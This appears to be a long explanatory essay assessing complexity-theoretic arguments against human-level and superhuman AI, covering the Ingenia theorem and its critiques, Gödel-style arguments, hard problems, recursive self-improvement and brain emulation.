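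Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human in a situation drawn from *D*. On the right, |*B_s*|/|*B*| is the score for choosing behaviours at random, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat it. Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) can be very small, as long as they are at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. Suppose *n* is 1,000, *d* is 2, and only one of two possible behaviours is human. A program that is right 50.0001% of the time would be good enough, and Ingenia would need to find one only once in a million attempts.

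The bar is low because a proof that even this is intractable would be stronger than a proof about a machine that behaves like a person nearly all the time. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow the candidate programs to be fast, so any difficulty must lie in finding the program, not in running it.

### The Ingenia theorem

The proof starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which isn't specifically about people. The solver receives a size limit *k* and examples that each pair a string *x* of *n* binary digits with a single binary digit *y*. The solver must decide which of two statements is true, given a guarantee that one of them is. Either some fast program of size at most *k* always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program within that limit, however slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *n* is 1,000 and *c* is 1/2,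 that advantage over guessing is about one in three billion.

Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether some small program can predict *y* from *x* perfectly or whether all small programs do little better than guessing. The proof constructs examples in which *y* is a secret digit, split among several parties so that only certain groups can reconstruct it. Each party's share is hidden in *x* with its own long random key. A program that predicts the secret must contain the keys of a group that can reconstruct it, and each key makes the program longer. A small program can therefore succeed only if a small enough group exists, and finding out whether one does is NP-hard.

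Suppose now that Ingenia had a polynomial method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human response, and set the memory limit *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times to produce many programs.
3. Test each program on fresh examples and keep the best one.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

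If a perfect program exists, each run has a probability of at least δ(*n*) of producing a program that beats chance. If that probability is 1%, the chance that 500 runs all fail is about 0.7%. If the program beats chance by one percentage point, a million fresh examples are enough to distinguish it from one that is guessing. If no program of the permitted size can beat chance, no run will produce one. The procedure takes polynomial time, so Ingenia's method would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

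They conclude from it that any attempt to scale up to situations of real-world complexity will consume an astronomical amount of time and data. Building language, reasoning and perception separately would not help. If engineers could both build and combine the parts efficiently, they would have an efficient way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

### What the theorem assumes

NP-hard problems are intractable only if some problems in NP have no efficient solution, and nobody has proved that. Hirahara's reduction also makes random choices, as *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) confirms. The Ingenia theorem therefore needs an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, namely that no efficient method can solve every problem in NP, even if it may make random choices and occasional mistakes. Most computer scientists also believe this, so a sceptic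 can reasonably rely on it.

The memory limit is a more serious problem. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule that fits his examples. The hard part is deciding whether a much smaller program would also fit them. An engineer with enough memory for the larger program could therefore easily fit the examples on which the proof depends. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia buy more memory, but this only replaces *K* with a larger limit in the same general problem. Real engineers need a program that works and fits on their computers, and it seldom has to be close to the smallest possible.

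There are other reasons to think that even large programs cannot learn some behaviour. For instance, if secure codes exist, no efficient learner can learn to decipher every one of them from examples. This kind of hardness depends on cryptographic assumptions, and Hirahara describes major obstacles to deriving it from NP-hardness alone.

### Human behaviour or any behaviour?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (preprint 2024, journal version 2026), Guerzhoy argues that the proof fails at a different point. Van Rooij and colleagues use *D* for the way people behave when they describe Ingenia's task, but in the proof *D* can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples, including Hirahara's hidden secrets. The reduction works only if Ingenia's method can learn from all of these distributions. A method that learns from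 people might be useless for recovering hidden secrets, just as a program that works on real wedding lists might fail on the host's altered list.

The proof works if *D* can be any such distribution, but AI-by-Learning is then the problem of learning every efficiently computable function from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s to be intractable. Nobody has shown that the problem is still hard if *D* has to be a distribution of human behaviour.

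Van Rooij had already stressed on social media that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes too little, since a fast program can also produce gibberish that no person would write. Human behaviour has far more structure. For example, chess players follow the rules, and photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects.

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do it well in 2012. A defender could reply that they succeeded at an intractable task by luck, or that ImageNet is a fixed collection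 that never grows. Neither reply works for Guerzhoy's other example, which is learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. The same reasoning would make this intractable, but it is easy for pictures of any size.

The low bar also causes trouble when *D* really does mean human behaviour. Suppose the situations are conversations and the behaviours are strings of a hundred letters and spaces. Almost all such strings are nonsense, so choosing at random would score practically zero. A program that always answered "Sorry, could you say that again?" would easily beat chance, because people might give that reply in a fair share of conversations. It would satisfy the formal definition without learning anything. A constant answer can't beat chance on Hirahara's examples, because the secret digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Van Rooij and colleagues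 could raise the bar, but they would then need a new proof that real human behaviour is hard to learn to that standard.

### An easy case of a hard problem

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one that someone might make about satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Suppose a museum manager is choosing who works on Sunday. Ana or Ben must work, Ben won't work without Carla, and Ana and Carla can't work together. If the manager leaves Ana out, Ben has to come, so Carla does too, and all three conditions are met. If this had led to a contradiction, the manager could have tried including Ana, and if that had also failed, there would be no solution.

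Each of these conditions has only two alternatives, so ruling out one forces the other. Computers can solve this version, called 2-SAT, quickly even for thousands of staff. When a condition can have three alternatives, such as "Ana, Ben or Carla must work", leaving Ana out still leaves a choice, and the choices multiply, which makes that version NP-hard. The museum's rota is a 2-SAT problem, so it is tractable even though SAT in general is NP-hard.

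Human behaviour might, like 2-SAT, have enough structure to be learnable, or it might not. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia's ideal conditions provide a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy answers that perfect data and free methods make the task easier, but requiring success on every distribution may make it harder. A bound calculated this way could be far above the true difficulty.

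Even in the general problem, hard cases might be rare. Heuristica is computer scientists' name for a hypothetical world in which some cases of NP problems are very hard but typical ones are easy. Hirahara lists ruling this out among the major open questions. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances in computing have already brought most of the practical benefits people once expected from a proof that P = NP.

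### What a repair would need

A repaired proof would have to define the distribution of human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn.

One could attempt this by pointing out that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, including ones that scramble a message beyond recovery, so some human behaviour would be as hard to learn as a code. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. If the training data include the person's working, the procedure may be easy to learn. If the data leave out something essential, the learner is certain to fail, but the failure is uninteresting. For example, nobody can predict a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key used only once, without seeing the pad. A machine that had the pad could encrypt a message as well as a person could, and being unable to guess someone else's pad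 would not make it less intelligent. The repair would therefore have to identify unlearnable behaviour that is relevant to intelligence.

It would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method before it is trained on any data. The convolutional network that succeeded on ImageNet checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns. This suits photographs, because a cat's ear looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. A method with no such assumptions would need far more examples.

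There is no limit to how much these assumptions can help. If a program that behaves like a person exists, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then so does a very fast "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but its existence means that the difficulty lies in finding good assumptions. Evolution found some that let a child learn from a few years of experience. The Ingenia theorem implies nothing about how long engineers will take to find assumptions that work for a machine.

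Even if the argument were repaired, it would apply only to matching human behaviour. That leaves an important gap for superhuman AI, because the argument would not cover a model that engineers reward for correct proofs, whether or not a person would have thought of them.

Guerzhoy does not claim that human-level AI is feasible. He says he has not proved the opposite of van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion, and he agrees with them that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. Researchers may never find assumptions good enough to train it, but nobody has proved that they won't.

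### From growth rates to dates

In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* presented the theorem as an established result. It said that the sun would die before anyone created AGI through machine learning, and called existing systems "decoys". A preprint of the article made one concession, in a footnote allowing that such systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". The preprint also said that they "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way. The published article says that they cannot "realistically" do so in a reliable, domain-general way.

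Van Rooij was less cautious in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article. She said that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained" to reach human level, and that even astronomical resources would not get companies close. Her claim goes beyond the theorem, even as she reads it, because enough resources would solve an intractable problem. The preprint does not cite Guerzhoy, and neither van Rooij nor her co-authors appear to have published a direct reply to him.

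The sun has about five billion years left, so the comparison is a claim about time. Even if the theorem applies to human behaviour, it doesn't imply any particular length of time, because it describes how work grows as *n* increases without limit. A growth rate does not fix the amount of work at any one size. For example, 2^*n* and 2^(*n*/1000) both grow exponentially, but when *n* is 10,000, the first is about 10^3010 and the second is 1,024. Polynomial methods can also be too slow to use. At the same size, a method that needs *n*^10 steps would take a computer running at 10^18 steps a second about 300 trillion years. NP-hardness also doesn't guarantee exponential growth, since the usual assumptions allow rates between polynomial and exponential.

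Van Rooij and colleagues say that human abilities can deal with an unlimited range of situations in principle, but in practice people take in a limited amount of information. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 10,000 working days would read 1.2 billion words, or roughly 60 billion binary digits. That is a very large *n*, but a machine would not have to handle larger situations to match the reader. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that NP-hardness does not show that any particular case is infeasible to solve.

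Whether exponential growth in learning time would delay human-level AI beyond 2126 depends on numbers that the theorem does not give. Suppose that learning to handle situations described by *n* binary digits takes 2^(*n*/*a*) steps, where *a* is a constant, and that affordable computing doubles every two years. It would double fifty times in a century, so the largest manageable *n* would rise by 50*a*. If *a* is 1, that is a gain of only 50 digits, which looks like a barrier. If *a* is a million, the gain is 50 million digits, or about ten novels' worth of text, and the exponential growth no longer looks like a barrier.

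To support the claim that superhuman AI cannot be built within a century, a sceptic would need to establish the minimum computation any method would need to learn human behaviour, for problems of the size people actually deal with, and give a reason to think that nobody will be able to do that much computation by 2126. Such minimums are extremely hard to prove. In 2022, Hirahara remarked on how little his field knew about the smallest circuits that could compute specific functions, even though those functions, unlike human behaviour, have exact definitions.

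## Do hard and unsolvable problems keep machines from surpassing people?

The Ingenia theorem concerns the work of producing a human-level machine. Other sceptics suppose that such a machine exists and look for problems it could not solve, either because no program can or because every method takes too long. Such a problem keeps machines below people only if people can solve it.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

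Mathematicians can express a branch of mathematics as a formal system, a set of axioms and rules exact enough for a computer to generate the theorems one by one. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, there is a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove *G*". If *F* proved *G*, it would contradict itself. Since *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, so *G* is true.

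The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this result separates people from machines, and Penrose revived the argument in 1989. In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose a program can prove exactly what some mathematician can prove. Its results are then the theorems of a formal system *F*.
2. If *F* is consistent, the program cannot prove *G*, although *G* is true.
3. The mathematician knows that her own reasoning is consistent, so she knows that *F* is.
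4. She can therefore prove *G*.
5. The program cannot, so it does not match her after all.

If this worked, it would defeat every program at once, including programs that nobody has written yet.

Most critics reject step 3. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, give the core objection, that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years deriving arithmetic from logical axioms. In 1902, when the second volume of this work was already at the printer's, a letter from Bertrand Russell showed him that the axioms were inconsistent.

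Without step 3, the mathematician can prove only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and the program can prove that too. Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a mathematician whose reasoning matched *F* would have the same limit as the program. She may feel sure that she is consistent, but Frege also felt sure of his system before Russell found a contradiction in it.

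People also have blind spots much like *G*. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave Lucas a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody concludes from this that Lucas was less intelligent than his colleagues.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan use the methods of Gödel and Turing to prove something narrower, and they do not try to show that people can outdo every program. They consider a system that may answer a question or decline to, and they define three properties:

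- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It is a *human-level reasoner* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system has all three properties.

In the proof, someone writes a program that asks the system whether this same program will always stop. If the system answers "yes", the program runs forever. If it gives any other reply, the program stops at once. Both "yes" and "no" would therefore be wrong, so an accurate system can only answer "don't know", and the program then stops. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can follow this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but the system itself has to abstain. Engineers could train a new version to handle this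 program, but someone could then write another program on which the new version would have to abstain.

People face the same problem. Suppose a colleague asks Maria, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Whether she answers "yes" or "no", she is wrong. She can avoid a mistake only by keeping quiet, and then everyone else knows that the right answer was "no". Similarly, a second machine that assumed the first was accurate could prove that the trap program stops. The theorem's limit therefore applies to the person or machine the question is about, while other people and machines can still answer correctly.

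The definitions are also very strict. No person meets the definition of accuracy, and no single person can solve every problem that someone can solve. The theorem places no limit on a trusted machine that occasionally makes mistakes, but Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to systems that give probabilities. If such a system always finishes its work and its probabilities are never off by more than 0.25, there is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99 and for which the system must give no answer.

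They accept that a system with these limits could solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their result is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a powerful machine as infallible. It has little bearing on whether a machine can do nearly all human cognitive work, because very little of that work involves predicting programs written to contradict predictions about them.

### The search for proofs

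In 1936 Church and Turing showed that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from given axioms. When AI research disappointed its funders in the 1970s, some critics argued that machines could not handle even the decidable parts of mathematics. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill described a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of combinations grows so fast that it cancels out any gain in computing power.

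A year later, the computer scientist Michael Rabin made the point with a theorem. He and Michael Fischer had studied statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. A program can decide every such statement. They proved, however, that whatever the program, some statements of each sufficiently great length *n* will take it more than

2^(2^(*cn*))

steps, where *c* is a fixed positive number. If *c* were 0.1, the formula would give about 4 billion steps for a statement of 50 symbols and about 10^308 for one of 100 symbols.

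Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, brought this argument up to date. Slightly reworded, their version is:

1. Settling open questions is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding which statements are provable is an accurate measure of how difficult that is.
2. This complexity is very high.
3. When a problem is that complex, no computer that people can build will be able to solve arbitrary cases of it in practice.
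4. AI will therefore not make it substantially easier to settle open questions.

Even if all of this is right, it does not make machines less capable than people. Dean and Naibo themselves say the task is hard for computers for essentially the same reason it is hard for mathematicians.

Dean and Naibo also identify the argument's weakest point. The theorems cover all possible statements, most of which nobody would ever want to prove, and the questions mathematicians care about might be easier. They compare this to testing whether a number is prime, which has long been unusually quick for numbers that are one less than a power of two. They write that it would be "highly germane" if automated techniques had already settled a longstanding open question.

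In 2024 they knew of no high-profile case, so they examined three smaller successes:

- In the 1990s a program settled a sixty-year-old question about the axioms of logic. Its successful run took eight days and 2.6 million attempts at rewriting equations, and the proof it found had 13 lines.
- In 2016 another program answered a question about colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, and the proof filled 200 terabytes.
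- The third success used a language model to write small programs that chose points on an eight-dimensional grid, with no three in a line. After about 2.5 million rounds, the researchers had a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

Dean and Naibo classify all three as brute force, since in each case a machine generated candidates and tested them until something worked. They point out that a search could settle each question by finding one suitable object. Most of the famous open problems make a claim about infinitely many numbers, which no search through examples can confirm. Dean and Naibo think automated solutions to such problems, if they ever come, "may still be a long way off".

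### The Riemann hypothesis

One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent form that needs only school mathematics. Write σ(*n*) for the sum of all the numbers that divide *n*, and *H* for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards,

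σ(*n*) ≤ *H* + e^*H* × ln *H*

For *n* = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.3, so 12 narrowly passes. A computer checking numbers one at a time could have disproved the hypothesis by finding one that failed, but could never have proved it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it. Alpöge also announced on the 20th that he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations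 of fluid flow, in a stronger form than OpenAI had in September. Dean and Naibo had listed that problem too.

Provability remains undecidable, as a defender of the proof-search argument can point out, and no future machine will change that. But the argument also depends on its first premise, that this general difficulty accurately measures how hard it is to settle the questions mathematicians ask. In these two cases, the general difficulty poorly predicted how hard the questions were to settle.

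The defender might also call this brute force on a larger scale, since, as Dean and Naibo themselves observed, every proof is a finite string of symbols that a search could in principle find. But if each of the 17 million lines had offered only two choices, there would have been about 10^5,100,000 candidates, so something must have guided the search extremely well. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he started the search in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved it to an area where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end. This sounds much like reasoning by analogy, which Dean and Naibo counted among the methods that distinguish human mathematics from brute force.

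Alpöge steered the work, so the proof does not show that a machine working alone can outdo every mathematician. But a person working with AI settled a question that had been open for 167 years, which is strong evidence against the conclusion that AI will not make open questions substantially easier to settle.

Two solved problems are weak evidence of how often machines succeed. To estimate that, we would need to know how many problems people gave to machines without result, and failures seldom make the news. Famous problems are also unrepresentative. They are harder than most, since generations of mathematicians have failed to solve them, but they are stated exactly and a computer can check the answers, which isn't true of deciding how a town should spend its road budget.

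Neither people nor machines had solved P versus NP, which is also on Dean and Naibo's list, as of early December 2026, so the problem is not evidence of a human advantage. A proof that P ≠ NP would not give people an advantage either. Aaronson has written that such a limit "might plausibly apply to human brains just as well as to electronic computers".

Mathematicians also want to know why a statement is true, and the machine has not yet helped much with that. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Someone still has to find the explanation, but no theorem in complexity theory implies that only a person can.

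### Hard problems outside mathematics

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh applies the same kind of reasoning to AI in general. He points out that even exponentially improving computers cannot keep up with a problem whose difficulty grows even faster, and that no improvement makes an undecidable problem decidable. He still expects superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, and doubts only that their intelligence will then grow exponentially.

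Nathan Myhrvold, once Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that, at least for now, people who work at the edge of computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that chess and Go are computationally hard in the same way, yet machines beat everyone at both.

Gwern sets out the reasoning behind such claims. Most tasks that matter belong to hard classes of problem, such as NP-hard problems, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals can. Solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run, so even the most intelligent machine would change very little. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks nearly every premise is doubtful or false.

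The theorems are mostly about exact answers to the worst cases, which people seldom need. A bakery, for example, can use a delivery route that is slightly longer than the shortest one. On a far larger scale, programs have found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points, and by 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Sometimes it is easier to change the problem, as when a warehouse owner paints lines on the floor so that a robot that sees badly can do its job.

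Complexity theory also doesn't account for differences in speed and resources. One agent may work a million times faster than another on problems that grow harder at the same rate for both. The extra speed helps little if the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but if it grows as the square of the size, the faster agent can handle problems a thousand times as large. A machine can also add more computers, while a person has no similar way to enlarge their brain.

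Nor do small advantages always have small effects. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with a 2016 program rated 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

A player that wins 94% of its games would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a delivery company that cuts its costs by 2% may take most of its rivals' customers if they all work on thin margins.

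Machines can also be copied. Producing one world-class Go player takes more than fifteen years and millions of children who try the game, but anyone with the files can copy a champion program to another computer in minutes. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, imagines a first human-level AI that needs 10,000 computers. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI would need about 100 computers after ten years and only one after twenty. By then, 10,000 computers could run 10,000 copies, and none of them would have to solve a harder problem than the first AI did.

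These replies defeat the claim that computational hardness holds machines at or below human level. They do not show that anyone will build a machine that surpasses people, and Walsh is right that some problems resist even good approximations. A sceptic could argue that much human work involves such problems and that the best people already do it about as well as anyone could. Perhaps no one, however clever, can predict much better than an experienced manager which of two similar applicants will still enjoy the job in ten years. If most work were like this, a machine could match the best people but never clearly exceed them. But complexity theory does not establish how close people come to the limit on such tasks, so the evidence would have to come from studying the tasks themselves.

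### If each mind is harder to design than the last

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could design one only 19% more intelligent, and the gains would keep shrinking until the machines had doubled the intelligence of the first one.

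These figures fit a simple rule. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence *J* takes *J*² units of work, and that a designer of intelligence *I* with resources *R* can do *R* × *I* units. The best mind that designer can build has intelligence

*J* = √(*RI*) = *c*√*I*, where *c* = √*R*

If the human team counts as 1 and builds a machine at 2, *c* must be 2. The next two machines reach about 2.83 (2√2) and 3.36. No later machine can pass 4, because a designer at 4 builds only another 4. In general, the ceiling is *c*², which equals *R*.

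In an earlier version of the post, which Gwern quotes, Naam said that the first machine could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure fits *c* = 1, since √2 is 1.41, or about 70% of 2. But if *c* were 1, the human team at 1 could have built only a machine at 1, so the machine at 2 would not exist. Gwern found the 70% figure baffling because a machine could always "design" an equal by copying itself.

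The table compares three cases.

| | *c* = 2 throughout | *R* starts at 4 and doubles with each new machine | *c* = 1, given a machine at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First machine | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second machine | 2.83 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Third machine | 3.36 | 8 | 1.19 |
| Fourth machine | 3.67 | 16 | 1.09 |
| Limit | 4 | none | 1 |

With *c* = 2, diminishing returns prevent a runaway but do not keep machines below people. Even the first machine is twice as capable as the entire team, which may number tens of thousands, and its successors are more capable still. Naam does not claim otherwise. He writes that he fully believes people can build digital minds, and argues only that it will take longer than enthusiasts expect.

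The ceiling also depends on resources staying fixed. If the designers get ten times as much computing power, money and time, *R* rises from 4 to 40 and so does the ceiling. If resources double with each new machine, intelligence doubles too, even though every step is as hard as Naam supposed. Naam acknowledged that his published growth curves left out new hardware from elsewhere.

Naam's own example shows how much steady improvement can matter. Intel used tens of thousands of engineers and perhaps millions of processors to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. As Naam says, this caused no explosion. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which multiplies it about a million times over forty years.

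Returns need not diminish as Naam assumed. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a forum post, describes a threshold for the returns to research on AI software. Above it, each doubling of the software's efficiency takes less time than the last, and below it, each takes more. Walsh expects diminishing returns, and gives the example of a machine whose every improvement is half the size of the one before, so that it never exceeds twice its original intelligence. He also doubts that skill at a task brings any skill at self-improvement, since networks that became better at recognising speech did not improve the methods for training networks. That was a fair point about speech recognition, but OpenAI's coding agents now do some of the research that goes into their successors.

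Gwern adds that diminishing returns are not new. A person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but together the extra neurons enabled people to land on the Moon.

Hertling agrees with Naam that there will be no sudden intelligence explosion, partly because testing takes time. If a machine that needs 10,000 computers tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself, one after another, at 12 hours each to train and test, a single round of improvement takes about 1.4 years. That is slower than the overnight takeoff of science fiction, but it would allow about seventy rounds in a century.

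## Could copying the brain or brute-force search succeed within a century?

Two routes to human-level AI require much less understanding of intelligence than designing a program does. Engineers could copy a working brain, or they could run an enormous search and keep whatever turned out to be intelligent. Since the human brain exists, there is a working example to copy and at least one solution for a search to find. The claim that superhuman AI cannot be built within a century therefore requires that neither route succeed before 2126.

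### Scanning, reconstruction and simulation

Brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, the language model would probably invent something. A true emulation would either contain the memory or report that it had none.

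Scanning starts with a dead brain, which technicians preserve with chemicals, cut into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph slice by slice with an electron microscope. In reconstruction, software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. For the simulation, programmers write equations for the neurons and connections, run them on a computer and compare the results with recordings from living animals.

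| Animal | Largest map that shows individual connections | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, 302 neurons | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain, about 140,000 neurons | Complete and corrected |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain | Imaged and traced, with corrections under way |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections | About 0.2% of the brain, with few neurons corrected |
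| Human | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, about 16,000 neurons | 0.00007% of the brain, with 104 neurons fully corrected |

A whole human brain is about 1.4 million times the size of the human sample. Imaging it at a resolution of ten nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), though the best compression methods can shrink such files up to 128-fold.

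Reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original roundworm project, published in 1986, and costs roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A further thousandfold cut would lower that to $8.6 billion, which a rich government could pay. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold in about forty years, and at that pace another thousandfold drop would take about 54 years.

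That figure could be too high or too low. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a fish larva, so each costs more to trace. But most of the expense has been human labour, which AI is now reducing. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest tracing software has cut the most important error rates at least tenfold, so correcting a map now costs about as much as taking the images.

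Simulations have gone furthest in animals whose wiring has been completely mapped. Models of the roundworm reproduce some of its behaviour in a simulated body, and models of the whole fly brain have predicted how its feeding and grooming circuits work. In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to run a detailed model of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. Other groups have run networks close to the size of a human brain, but with much simpler neurons and without any real person's wiring.

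Computing power probably isn't what holds brain emulation back. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of one mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If each human neuron needed the same, a few hundred modern AI chips could do the arithmetic, but the memory would come to 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each. The chips would also have to exchange signals quickly, and more realistic neurons would need more computation, memory and communication. Even so, the largest AI companies already own far more than 9,000 AI chips.

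### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome made with an electron microscope shows where neurons connect, but it mostly leaves out which chemical carries the signal, which receptors pick it up and how easily each neuron fires. It also omits the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and it records a single moment, although learning keeps altering the connections.

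To fill these gaps, researchers record activity in living brains, which is harder than scanning dead ones. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. In mice, the largest recording covers about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep complete recordings of mammalian brains extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

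Some researchers propose to get around the physical limits on recording a large brain by inferring its activity from its structure alone. They would first learn how structure determines activity by making complete recordings and maps of the brains of worms, flies and fish. Mapping a large brain does not face the same limits as recording it, because researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue. Nobody knows whether the inference will work, or which details an emulation can safely omit.

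Sceptics conclude that researchers will never close the gap. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can measure enough of a brain to model it. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers made a similar objection in forum comments posted as tim_dettmers, and added that no classical computer will ever match the brain's computing density. An emulation would not have to match it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that drew a million times as much power would use 20 megawatts, or 2% of what a one-gigawatt data centre can draw.

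The objection about measurement is stronger. Researchers have had a map of the roundworm's wiring since 1986 and still cannot emulate the whole animal. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so slow progress is weak evidence about what a large, well-funded effort would achieve. The Allen Institute, which employs one of the report's contributors, calls emulating a human brain "a matter of when, not if" and thinks it is probably a few decades away. That is an optimistic guess from people in the field, and Chalmers's deliberately cautious timetable ran to about 2300. To show that emulation cannot succeed before 2126, someone would have to identify a detail that it needs and that no scan or inference could supply by then.

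A faithful copy would also be no smarter than the original. To get superhuman AI this way, engineers would have to run the copy faster, have many copies work together, or improve it.

### Repeating evolution

Programmers could imitate evolution by brute force, starting with simple artificial animals, each controlled by a small network of neurons. The computer would repeatedly score how well each animal did and copy the most successful ones with random changes, so the programmers wouldn't need to know why those animals succeeded.

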